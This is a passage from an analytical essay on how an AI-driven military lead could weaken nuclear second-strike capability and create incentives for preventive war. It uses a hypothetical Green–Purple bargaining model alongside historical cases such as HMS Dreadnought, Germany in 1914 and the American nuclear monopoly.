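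That network had no air gap and no active defenders, so the results don't refute him, but they do make it riskier to assume that careful professionals can build a system AI can't enter. An air gap also depends on people respecting it, and staff at an isolated site still have to install new parts and software.

Printed codes are more secure. No computer can break them if they are truly random and the sender uses each one only once and keeps it secret. This addresses a warning from Pruet and colleagues that an AI breakthrough in codebreaking could expose military communications to forged messages. But codes don't prevent jamming, so Green might silence Purple's commanders without being able to impersonate them.

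The weapons are probably safer than the command system. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear warheads are simple devices by modern standards and aren't connected to outside networks, and that missiles can run on 1950s technology. But command systems are becoming more complicated. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) describes the modernisation of America's nuclear command system as long overdue, and Lin reports that senior American officers want to integrate nuclear and conventional command seamlessly. That integration would undermine the isolation that Fearon's argument depends on. AI can also help the defender. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say the Pentagon is already bringing it into the cyber defence of nuclear command.

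Fearon's conclusion therefore still holds for a large, dispersed force, but with less margin. If Green has a 0.95 chance of success against each target, even a 10% chance of disabling Purple's command raises Green's chance of avoiding immediate retaliation from 0.5% to about 10%. The prize needed to justify an attack falls from roughly 200 times the damage from retaliation to about 9 times. Attacking would still be a terrible gamble, but the improvement in Green's odds gives Purple a good reason to make sure its forces could fire without contact with the capital.

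### The dangers of restoring a threatened deterrent

The simplest fix is to build more weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) lists this as one way to offset better tracking, but warns that it leads to arms races. If Green has a 0.99 chance of destroying each target, Purple can cut Green's chance of destroying them all from 35% to 12% by doubling its force to 208 targets. But Green can't be sure the new missiles aren't meant for a first strike, and it may respond with more missiles or better sensors. Scarcity makes the race harder on Purple, which has the smaller economy.

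Purple could instead adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing as soon as its sensors report an attack. Its missiles would no longer need to survive a strike, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. The policy would also work much better against ballistic missiles than against the attack Aschenbrenner imagines, because thousands of tiny saboteurs would not look like a missile launch. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect states that fear losing their weapons to move towards hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous signs seriously. For example, a Purple general might have to treat a power cut at a missile base as the start of a war.

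Delegation gives officers outside the capital the authority to launch. Goldstein and Salib note that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. They add that the United States might extend this authority to others if it feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate the president. Green would then have to stop every authorised officer, but each of them could also start a nuclear war by mistake. If Purple authorises ten commanders, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching without cause, the chance of at least one such launch within 20 years is about 18%.

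A "dead hand" system would go further and launch automatically unless someone kept cancelling it. The Soviet Union developed a similar system, Perimeter. According to most accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

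Automating retaliation is tempting partly because it makes the threat more believable. Green might doubt that Purple's president would order retaliation after the war was already lost, but an automated system would launch without that order. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Reduced control would also make it much harder to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

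Governments have so far been cautious. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it. A human with only two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still technically be in control. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that assurances from several governments rule out handing launch decisions to AI.

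Present restraint is weak evidence about the intermediate scenario, because no major power yet believes it is about to lose its deterrent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to use AI dangerously in nuclear systems. A large Green lead would reduce Purple's confidence, so Purple could become reckless even if Green did not intend to attack.

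Some of Fearon's remedies carry similar risks. A smuggled bomb would be hard for Green to destroy, but if Green's police found one, the government would not know how many others there were and might attack Purple before finding out. Fearon acknowledges that restoring a second-strike capability could be dangerous as well as expensive.

### What nuclear deterrence leaves exposed

Even a perfectly secure second strike protects only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib observe that Russia's invasion of Ukraine didn't threaten America's existence, so American nuclear weapons didn't stop it. They expect that a state with a large AI lead could usually win proxy wars, in which at least one nuclear power acts through a smaller ally or client. By their reasoning, if America lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably couldn't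 use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

This is a version of the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. When two states can each survive an attack and retaliate, both have strong reasons to avoid all-out war. But each may then feel freer to start a smaller conflict, because it expects the other to hold back. Protecting Purple's missiles would make a disarming strike less likely, but it might also embolden either side in a fight over Orange's waters.

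Fearon's account of crises shows how far this freedom extends. He writes that great-power conflicts used to resemble wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Nuclear weapons turned them into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even with weaker forces. Suppose that losing Orange's waters would be a loss of 1 for Green and 3 for Purple, and nuclear war a loss of 100 for each. Green should then accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 1%, and Purple up to about 3%, so Purple can outbid Green.

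Suppose Green's AI can destroy many of Purple's missiles and intercept some of the rest, which reduces Green's expected loss in a nuclear war from 100 to 20. Green should then accept up to a 5% risk of war, which is more than Purple should accept. In this example, Green gains coercive leverage without coming close to a successful disarming strike, whereas Fearon expects AI to bring little such leverage over nuclear states. Purple's leaders would have reason to worry about improvements in Green's forces long before they feared losing every missile.

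Speed could also decide the contest. If Green's drones occupied the disputed waters in a day, Purple would have to accept the loss or raise the risk of nuclear war to reverse it. Fearon thinks early users of military AI could seize marginal territory in this way, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks AI would favour defenders overall, because an attacker has to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. That would help Orange if it had time to acquire such weapons before the attack.

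A small war can also affect nuclear forces, by accident or on purpose. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could strike nuclear-weapons infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He says India attacked such infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but a Purple government that already doubted its ability to retaliate after a first strike might interpret such an attack as the start of a disarming strike.

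States without nuclear weapons are the most exposed. Orange has no second strike, so it depends on Green's willingness to risk its own cities for a small ally. If Purple held the AI lead instead, Orange might reasonably doubt that Green would take that risk, and a neutral country would have even less protection. Some of these states would probably consider building their own nuclear weapons. But their first arsenals would be small, and a small force, such as ten launchers, is the easiest for a state with better sensors to destroy.

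## Working out whether preventive war would pay

Purple's leaders might accept a serious risk of nuclear war if they expected peace to be even worse for them. Green's leaders might reason the same way once their lead began to shrink. An analyst has to value war and peace in the same units to judge whether either side would attack.

### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

Suppose Orange's waters are worth 10, Green and Purple have an even chance of winning them in a war, and each side would lose 1 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can then expect 5 − 1 = 4 from war. Any division that gives each side more than 4, such as an even split, is better for both than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fail to find such a division. He found two convincing answers. States have private information that they have reasons to misrepresent,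 and they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a bargain.

Private information can lead the two sides to disagree about who would win. If Purple believes it has an 80% chance, it will demand at least 7. Green, which still thinks the odds are even, will concede no more than 6, so the talks fail. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that AI makes this problem worse, because satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it. Cyber weapons add to the problem, because Green can't prove that it has found a flaw in Purple's networks without giving Purple the chance to repair it.

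But better information would not always prevent a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in the standard models of private information, states that knew everything about each other would always settle. But in practice, a state sometimes attacks because it has become sure that it faces an opponent it would rather fight than accommodate. If Purple's spies confirmed that Green was about to pull far ahead, Purple might become more likely to attack.

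A third cause sometimes suggested is that some prizes can't be divided. A decisive advantage looks like such a prize, since two rivals can't both have it. Powell replies that they could still draw lots for it. In the example, a coin toss for all the waters is worth 5 to each side, while war is worth 4. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so Powell treats indivisible prizes as another commitment problem.

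### A model of the declining state's choice

The commitment problem is most severe when power is shifting. The following model puts Purple in the position of the declining state, at the point where Green has designed its new weapons but not yet built them. It rests on these assumptions:

- Green and Purple are the only states that matter, and each acts as a single decision maker who cares only about average results.
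- They dispute one thing, Orange's waters, which are worth 1 a year forever. Each state values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so the waters are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total.
- A war is final. The winner keeps the waters forever and the loser gets nothing.
- Purple would win a war with probability *p*₁ = 0.5 this year and *p*₂ = 0.2 in any later year, and both sides know it.
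- War costs each side *c* = 1, whoever wins and whenever it happens.
- No one can enforce a promise about future years.

War this year is worth 10*p*₁ − *c* to Purple, which is 5 − 1 = 4. To keep the peace, Green can offer Purple all of the waters this year, which is worth 1. Next year, Purple could still fight, but that would be worth only 10*p*₂ − *c* = 1, so a Green that bargains hard will leave it exactly that much. Peace is then worth

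1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10*p*₂ − *c*) = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

The "max" is there because Purple can always give up the waters without a fight. War is worth more than twice as much to Purple as peace, so Purple attacks, even without fearing an attack by Green. Bas and Coe (2012) note in *Arms Diffusion and War* that the declining state in Fearon's model fights because it fears the terms of the later peace.

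The figure of 1.9 assumes that Green takes everything it can. Powell instead asks how much a rising state could credibly promise. By next year, Green could get 10 × 0.8 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so no one will believe a promise that leaves it with less. That leaves at most 3 for Purple, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to it. Purple still attacks, but peace now falls short of war by 0.3 instead of 2.1.

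Powell generalizes this to show that bargaining fails when the rising state's power grows by more in one period than the two states would save by not fighting. Green could get 4 from war this year and 7 next year, and the 7 is worth 6.3 today, so its power grows by 2.3. The two states together could get 8 from fighting now, out of a prize worth 10, so peace would save 2. Since 2.3 is more than 2, even the largest credible promise falls short by the difference, 0.3.

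He shows that the rule also covers pre-emptive attacks, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and letting the enemy strike first lowers it to 40%. Then no division of the prize satisfies both sides if war would destroy less than a sixth of it.

The rule also applies when the disputed thing is a source of power. If Orange's chip factories were at stake, each concession would make the next demand harder to resist. According to Powell, small concessions needn't lead to war, but a sudden jump in power can. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to cause war. Handing over a few fishing grounds would not change the odds that much, but handing over most of the world's best chip plants might.

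### How much the cost of war matters

In the model, peace becomes more attractive as the losses from war, *c*, rise. If Green bargains hard, peace is as good as war for Purple once *c* reaches 4, because war is then worth 5 − 4 = 1, the same as Purple gets from holding the waters this year. If Green is generous, the threshold is only about 1.16 for each side, because higher losses also weaken Green's future threats and let it promise more.

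Nuclear weapons can push the cost past either threshold without making nuclear war likely. Suppose that a nuclear war would cost Purple 100, ten times the total value of the waters. A 3% chance that its attack would lead to one adds 3 to the expected cost and raises *c* from 1 to 4, so Green does not need to convince Purple that retaliation is certain.

By the same calculation, nuclear deterrence works much less well against a state that expects to lose its independence than against one fighting over fish, because a nuclear war can hardly be ten times worse than losing everything. If Purple values its independence at 10 and a nuclear war would do it another 10 in damage, the chance of nuclear war has to reach 30% before Purple prefers peace with a Green that bargains hard.

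### How quickly the balance shifts

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose that Purple's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but by 0.05 a year over six years. In the first year, war is worth 4, as before. If Purple waits, it can get 1 from the waters this year and can still go to war next year, when war would be worth 3.5, so peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. Peace remains better in each later year, even if Green bargains hard throughout. The strongest reason to expect slow diffusion to be calmer is that, although Green would have to give Purple most of the waters in the early years, it would never have to promise more than Purple can believe.

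A delay before a sudden shift doesn't help in the same way. If Green's weapons will arrive in two years instead of one, and Purple holds half of the waters in the meantime, waiting a year and then fighting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1. That is slightly better than fighting now, so Purple postpones the war instead of giving it up. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) reaches a similar result with a model in which one state watches another's nuclear programme. Without a deal, the watcher waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. A long delay in fielding the weapons could therefore produce years of calm followed by a crisis just before the first ones reach Green's forces, unless Purple uses the time to find a defence.

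### What scarcity adds

In the model, Purple would accept peace if Green gave it an extra amount each year that Green could never take back. That amount is 0.21 if Green bargains hard, since ten times 0.21 makes up the shortfall of 2.1, and 0.03 if Green is generous.

Whether Green can afford this depends on what is at stake. Green's annual output is again 100 and Purple's is 60. If the waters are worth 5 a year, the larger payment comes to about 1 a year, or a third of what Green gains from 3% growth. If Purple fears for its independence and values that at its entire output, the payment rises to 12.6 a year, and Green would need about four years of growth to cover it. The same payment would be much easier to afford if Green's output doubled in a year, because it would take only an eighth of the increase.

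It doesn't make the payment credible, however, because if Green can break its promise about the waters next year, it can also stop paying then. Delaney adds that nobody could punish a state with a decisive advantage for doing so.

Green could solve this by paying in advance with something that Purple can use up or keep safe. It would have to hand over 2.1 at once instead of 0.21 a year. For the waters, that is 10.5, about a tenth of Green's annual output, which is painful but possible. For Purple's independence, it is 126, more than Green produces in a year. Scarcity therefore matters most here, because it limits what Green can pay before the balance shifts, while Purple can still trust the offer.

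Bas and Coe give another reason to doubt advance transfers. If Green gave up territory or other sources of strength, the new weapons would still shift the balance afterwards, so Purple would demand another transfer to compensate. They argue that if the technology had large effects, these transfers would soon threaten Green's existence. Their objection applies less to goods that Purple simply consumes.

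Powell describes a second way scarcity can cause war, even without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state that attacks and wins can stop paying. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He seems to have believed that deterrence would work but to have worried about paying for it.

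In Powell's model, two very patient states compare the share of their combined output that they spend on arms with the share that a war would destroy. If Green and Purple spend 6% on deterring each other, at least one of them would prefer a war that permanently destroyed less than 6%. If a state's chance of winning is also 10 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it waits to be attacked, that threshold rises to about 14.5%. A nuclear war would destroy far more. But a state that expected a quick disarming strike to succeed might compare a small loss with decades of paying for an arms race, and AI could make that race more expensive.

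### The leader's own motive to attack

Green also faces a decline once Purple begins to copy its weapons. The table repeats the calculation for Green, assuming its chance of winning is 0.8 during its monopoly and 0.5 afterwards, a shift the same size as the one Purple faced.

| | Purple, before Green's weapons arrive | Green, before Purple catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, now and later | 0.5, then 0.2 | 0.8, then 0.5 |
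| Value of war now | 4 | 7 |
| Value of peace if the rival bargains hard | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Value of peace if the rival is generous | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Cost of war at which peace is as good, with a hard rival | 4 | 7 |
| The same, with a generous rival | 1.16 | 1.32 |

Green also prefers war, and it would take larger expected losses to deter Green than Purple, mainly because Green is more likely to win and so can lose more in the fighting and still come out ahead. Green's expected losses may also be lower than Purple's, since the AI that improves its odds could also help it destroy or intercept Purple's missiles.

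Green could use its monopoly to demand the waters peacefully, and the model lets it take all of them while its lead lasts. Green might still fight because Purple can't commit to not reclaiming them once it has caught up. To prevent that, Green would have to stop Purple from ever catching up, and Purple can't credibly promise to stay weak forever, just as Green can't credibly promise permanent restraint.

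Green's motive to attack also strengthens Purple's. Suppose Purple expects to match Green's weapons after one year. It could give up the waters for that year and then return to even odds, with a war option again worth 4. Peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 4.24, which is slightly better than war. (With a two-year monopoly, the figure is 3.92, which is slightly worse.) Purple should therefore be able to tolerate a short Green lead, but only if Green does not attack during it, and the table shows that Green would want to. If Purple expects that attack, peace is again worth only 1.9, and Purple has a reason to fight first.

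Bas and Coe found this kind of chain in their 2012 model, in which either state may acquire a new military technology by chance each year. War can break out before either state has the technology if both fear that war will follow once one of them gets it. Where one state already has it, war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting. Their model also corrects earlier work's simplifying assumption that every future shift would favour the same state. That assumption does not hold in the contest between Green and Purple, where the advantage moves to Green and then back towards Purple.

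A leader might also have a domestic motive for war. Powell considers a government that shares its country's wealth with political opponents and is more likely to stay in office if it wins a war. Suppose Green's government must give its opponents at least a fifth of that wealth, and has a 50% chance of keeping power in peacetime and an 80% chance after a victory. If it had an 80% chance of winning the war, and the war would destroy less than about 22% of the prize, it would reject every settlement that Purple would accept. Green as a whole would be better off with peace, but the government would still choose war because the opposition has no credible way to compensate it for the risk of losing office.

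### Doubt about the rival's progress

So far, we have assumed that both sides know exactly when the shift will come. In reality, Purple would have to guess. Suppose it now holds half of the waters, and Green's weapons will either arrive next year or never work. If they never work, Purple keeps its half, which is worth 5. If they arrive and Green bargains hard, Purple gets 0.5 this year and 0.9 × 1 from the later years, for a total of 1.4. War now is still worth 4. Purple does better by attacking if it puts the chance of Green's success above about 28%. If it expects Green to be generous, the threshold rises to about 56%.

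These thresholds mean that Purple could rationally start a war over a programme that would probably have failed. Bas and Coe draw the same conclusion from their 2012 model. States act on the shifts in power they expect, so they sometimes fight over a shift that never happens and sometimes ignore one that does. Bas and Coe think the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without a war partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb.

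Green also has some control over whether the shift happens. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power result from military investments that states choose to make, and that secrecy therefore matters more than the size of the shift. If Purple could see every investment, Green would know that building the weapons meant war, and would not build them. If Green can hide its work, it may try to finish the arsenal before Purple finds out, and Purple, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence.

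This argument is weaker when applied to AI. A government can cancel a secret missile programme, but AI companies improve their models to make money, and some of the same advances have military uses. Green would have to forgo commercial growth as well as weapons to give up those advances. Purple would need a much stronger threat to make Green do that, and would find it harder to tell which investments were hostile.

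How much rivals can see is also uncertain. IAPS expects China to follow American AI development closely and doubts that American companies can keep their technical progress secret. If so, Chinese leaders' fears should roughly match the real danger. But IAPS notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders could have excellent intelligence on American progress and still misjudge what it means.

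Better monitoring may not keep the peace either. In their 2016 model, Bas and Coe find that policies meant to slow a nuclear programme, or to help others watch it, can encourage a state to pursue one. In their work on deals to stop nuclear programmes, they find that a deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, because the state is giving up more, and the other side must back it with the threat of immediate conflict. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue its work. Similarly, Green might reject modest limits on its AI now because it expects Purple to offer far more later. Both would then have to bargain when the danger of war was greatest.

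### Doubt about whether an attack would work

Purple may also be unsure whether its attack would succeed. In the basic model, with *c* = 1, attacking is worthwhile only if Purple's present chance of winning is above 29% when Green bargains hard, or 47% when Green is generous. The assumed chance of 50% leaves little room for error, especially since Purple must both win the waters and stop Green from recovering its lead. If Purple had a 50% chance of winning the battle, and only half of those victories would stop Green's AI programme, its overall chance of success would be 25%, too low to justify attacking.

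Green could make such failures more likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a recommendation from RAND researchers to invest in "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that a few strikes can't stop a country's progress towards AGI. Purple would face a milder form of the same problem if it chose sabotage instead of war. Bas and Coe point out that a limited attack is less destructive but may need repeating, so its appeal depends on how long each attack delays the rival and what the attacker loses by carrying it out.

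Green, the leader, faces a different uncertainty. It knows what its own weapons can do, but it must find and destroy a programme that Purple is presumably trying to hide, and perhaps also the nuclear forces Purple would use to retaliate. If Green overestimates its sensors, it could think its chance of winning is 80% when it is really 40%. War would then be worth 3 to Green instead of the 7 it expected, which is less than either of its peaceful outcomes in the table.

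### How likely a preventive attack is

The RAND recommendation comes from the most direct study of this question, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identify four variables that determine whether a state would attack, and each has a counterpart in the model:

| Variable | Counterpart in the model |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | How far and how fast a state's chance of winning falls |
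| How effective an attack would be | The chance of winning now |
| What an attack would cost | *c*, including the risk of nuclear war |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | Whether the rising state would use its new strength |

The model has so far assumed that Green would always exploit its advantage. If Purple isn't sure of this, the 28% threshold applies to the chance that Green will both gain the lead and exploit it. If Purple sees a 60% chance of a Green breakthrough and a 40% chance that Green would then exploit it, the combined risk is 24%, and Purple should keep the peace. Political relations therefore affect the decision even when both sides agree about the technology.

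Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for how pressure to attack could lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. According to passages that Clark quotes, the risk rises if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and rises further if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

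Their ranking fits the table, in which the leader is more likely to win and harder to deter. A monopolist would also have seen what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to fight over something that might never work. Most people would call an annual risk of 2% "low", but over ten years it adds up to about an 18% chance of war. The two risks also aren't independent, since a rival that thinks a monopolist would attack has more reason to prevent the monopoly.

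Delaney is more worried. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Other states' sovereignty would then depend on a rival's promises, which nobody could enforce, and he thinks this could give them a strong self-interested case for going to war before it gained that advantage. He does not predict war, but the argument has led him to think it more likely than he did before. He suggests looking for ways to make commitments believable, such as much better lie detection or an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others.

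One reader who had studied the question replied to Delaney that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10%, because a rival's second strike is so hard to eliminate. This disagreement matters a great deal in the model. At 10%, Purple is well below the 28% threshold, however hostile it thinks Green is. At 50%, it crosses the threshold if it thinks Green is at least 56% likely to exploit the advantage. But those figures set the losses from war at only 1. If the risk of nuclear war raises them to 4, Purple needs to be about 89% sure that Green will both gain the advantage and exploit it. Delaney's estimate alone would not justify attacking a nuclear power over Orange's waters, though it might if Purple thought its survival was at stake.

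Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate a rival's programme. The leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. A second reader of Delaney's essay made the related point that advanced AI will mostly appear as a useful commercial product, and its military uses will grow too gradually to cause alarm.

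The doubt about leaders' beliefs is the least durable of these, because better AI would weaken it. Rendall and colleagues accept that states might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as they say the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's best AI systems were visibly improving themselves explosively fast. In the model, visible self-improvement would make a shift look likelier and faster to Purple but leave the cost of war unchanged. If the cost of nuclear war was already high enough to deter Purple, visible self-improvement would make a difference only if it also changed what Purple thought it stood to lose.

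They also warn that, because of Taiwan's chips, an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. China and the United States could fight over its status even if neither had planned to attack the other's AI programme. Once they were fighting, much of what had deterred a preventive attack would no longer apply. Bombing a data centre in peacetime means starting a war between nuclear powers, but a government already in that war would weigh only the extra risk of escalation against the chance to remove a rival's lead.

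## Checking the judgement against past military revolutions

In theory, both Purple and Green have reasons to attack, but Burdette and Demelash think an attack is unlikely. Past shifts in military power can help check both conclusions.

### What counts as a military revolution

The American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. He says a revolution happens only when armies put new technology into many of their weapons, find new ways of fighting with it and reorganise themselves around it. Together these changes often make them at least ten times as effective.

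Krepinevich estimates that the change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about 50 years, and that the nuclear revolution, including missiles and plans for using them, took about 15. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* objected in the 1990s that the word "revolution" implies a suddenness that isn't there. Krepinevich replies that the recognition is sudden. Armies can realise within a few years that their old measures of strength no longer work, much as water cools gradually but freezes at one temperature. The moment of recognition may matter more than the moment of invention for judging the danger of war, because leaders act on what they think is coming.

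Horowitz explains why some militaries adopt new methods sooner than others by how much money and reorganisation the methods require. All of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and concentrate troops quickly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy was committed to battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot for their guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and saw that carriers could strike on their own.

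Technologies that only armies want, such as stealth, spread slowly when they are expensive and complex. Commercial demand drives AI, so it should reach Purple sooner. Green might even reorganise more slowly than Purple if its generals had more reason to be proud of their existing forces.

Five questions make the historical cases comparable: how large the lead was, how early rivals saw it, how long it lasted, what effect scarcity had, and whether anyone attacked because of the lead.

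### Gunpowder artillery and HMS Dreadnought

Europeans had a recipe for gunpowder by 1267 and significant numbers of cannon about 60 years later. But Krepinevich dates the artillery revolution to the 1420s, when more and more besieged cities surrendered because guns had wrecked their defences. Rivals therefore had almost a century of warning. The guns were expensive, and by 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on traditional equipment. Rich states used their guns to subdue weaker neighbours and rebellious nobles, then spent the extra revenue on more guns. Their advantage shrank once Italian engineers built low, thick, angled walls that could withstand cannon. This design, which Geoffrey Parker describes in *The Military Revolution* (1988), spread in the decades after 1500.

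The next case involves two industrial powers, Britain and Germany. Britain launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought in February 1906 and had it in service by December. It carried ten 12-inch guns, compared with four on earlier battleships, and could reach 21 knots, compared with about 18. Germany's first equivalent, Nassau, entered service in October 1909, so Britain had this type of battleship for 34 months before Germany did.

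The new ship also devalued Britain's older fleet, the largest in the world. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), this helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace. Niall Ferguson, in *The Pity of War* (1998), puts Britain's advantage in warship tonnage at 3.7 to 1 in 1900, 2.3 to 1 in 1910 and 2.1 to 1 in 1914. Some of that change was unrelated to Dreadnought, since Germany had begun expanding its navy in 1898. Financial limits then slowed Germany's expansion. Nassau cost about 37 million marks, one and a half times as much as the battleships before it, and from 1912 the government gave priority to the army.

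In 1904 and again in 1908, Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy and the main force behind Dreadnought, suggested to King Edward VII that the navy take a quicker course and destroy the German fleet in harbour, much as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Arthur Marder's *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* (1961) records that the king answered the first suggestion by saying Fisher must be mad. Fisher made that suggestion about a year before work on Dreadnought began, so the new ship can't have prompted it. He was reacting to the growth of a rival fleet, and his motive resembled the one Green would have once Purple began to catch up.

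The Germans took the danger seriously. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned their fleet, expected it to pass through a "danger zone" in which it would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. Jonathan Steinberg, in *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966), describes the panic in the port of Kiel in January 1907 after a rumour that Fisher was coming.

Britain had a motive to attack, and arguably the means, but its government never adopted Fisher's idea. Britain could keep its lead by spending more. The navy's annual budget rose from about £31 million in 1907 to more than £51 million in 1914, a heavy burden but much cheaper than a war with Germany. Green would have the same alternative only if it could afford to stay ahead.

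### German fear of Russia's growth

By 1914, Germany's leaders were more worried about Russia. Russia's "Great Programme" would add nearly half a million men to a peacetime army of about 1.4 million by 1917, and French loans were helping to pay for railways to carry them west. Norman Stone's *The Eastern Front* (1975) describes Russian plans to have about 100 divisions ready within 18 days of mobilising, almost as fast as Germany could. German war plans relied on defeating France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its army, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened the plan.

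Russia was not yet ahead, but it was widely expected to be in about three years. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a chance of winning. Annika Mombauer discusses this recollection in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* (2001).

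Rendall and colleagues write that states have historically resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage. They cite Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which explains Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 largely by its fear of Russia. Other historians disagree. Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), put more weight on German ambition, and Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility across several governments.

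The archival evidence can be read in more than one way. According to Admiral Georg von Müller's diary, Moltke told the Kaiser at a meeting in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that sooner was better. But Müller also wrote that Tirpitz wanted to wait another 18 months and that the meeting achieved almost nothing.

The assassination of the Austrian heir in Sarajevo started the July crisis, but fear of Russia probably made Germany's leaders more willing to risk a general war once the crisis had begun. Something similar could happen over Orange if Purple let a collision at sea escalate because it expected to be weaker in two years.

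Scarcity also seems to have made this war more likely. By Ferguson's figures, Germany spent just under 4% of its national product on defence in 1913, compared with about 5% in France and Russia. The German economy could have supported a larger army, but the federal constitution and party politics made it hard to raise taxes. Ferguson argues that a better-funded army would have left German generals less afraid of the future. If he is right, an analyst should look at how much of a country's output its government can tax, as well as the output itself.

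### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had few nuclear weapons during its monopoly from July 1945 to August 1949, even though that monopoly looks like the largest military lead in modern history. David Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982), which uses declassified records, gives totals of 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. All of them were unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. The air force had only about 30 aircraft that could carry them.

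In May 1949, a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore deter the United States without nuclear weapons, by threatening America's allies.

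Stalin's spies told him of the American project before the first test, and his scientists built a close copy of one of the American bombs. American analysts had much worse information about the Soviet project. A declassified CIA memorandum dated 20 September 1949, held by the National Security Archive, gives mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks before the memorandum. Bas and Coe think this kind of misjudgement helped the American nuclear monopoly end without a war.

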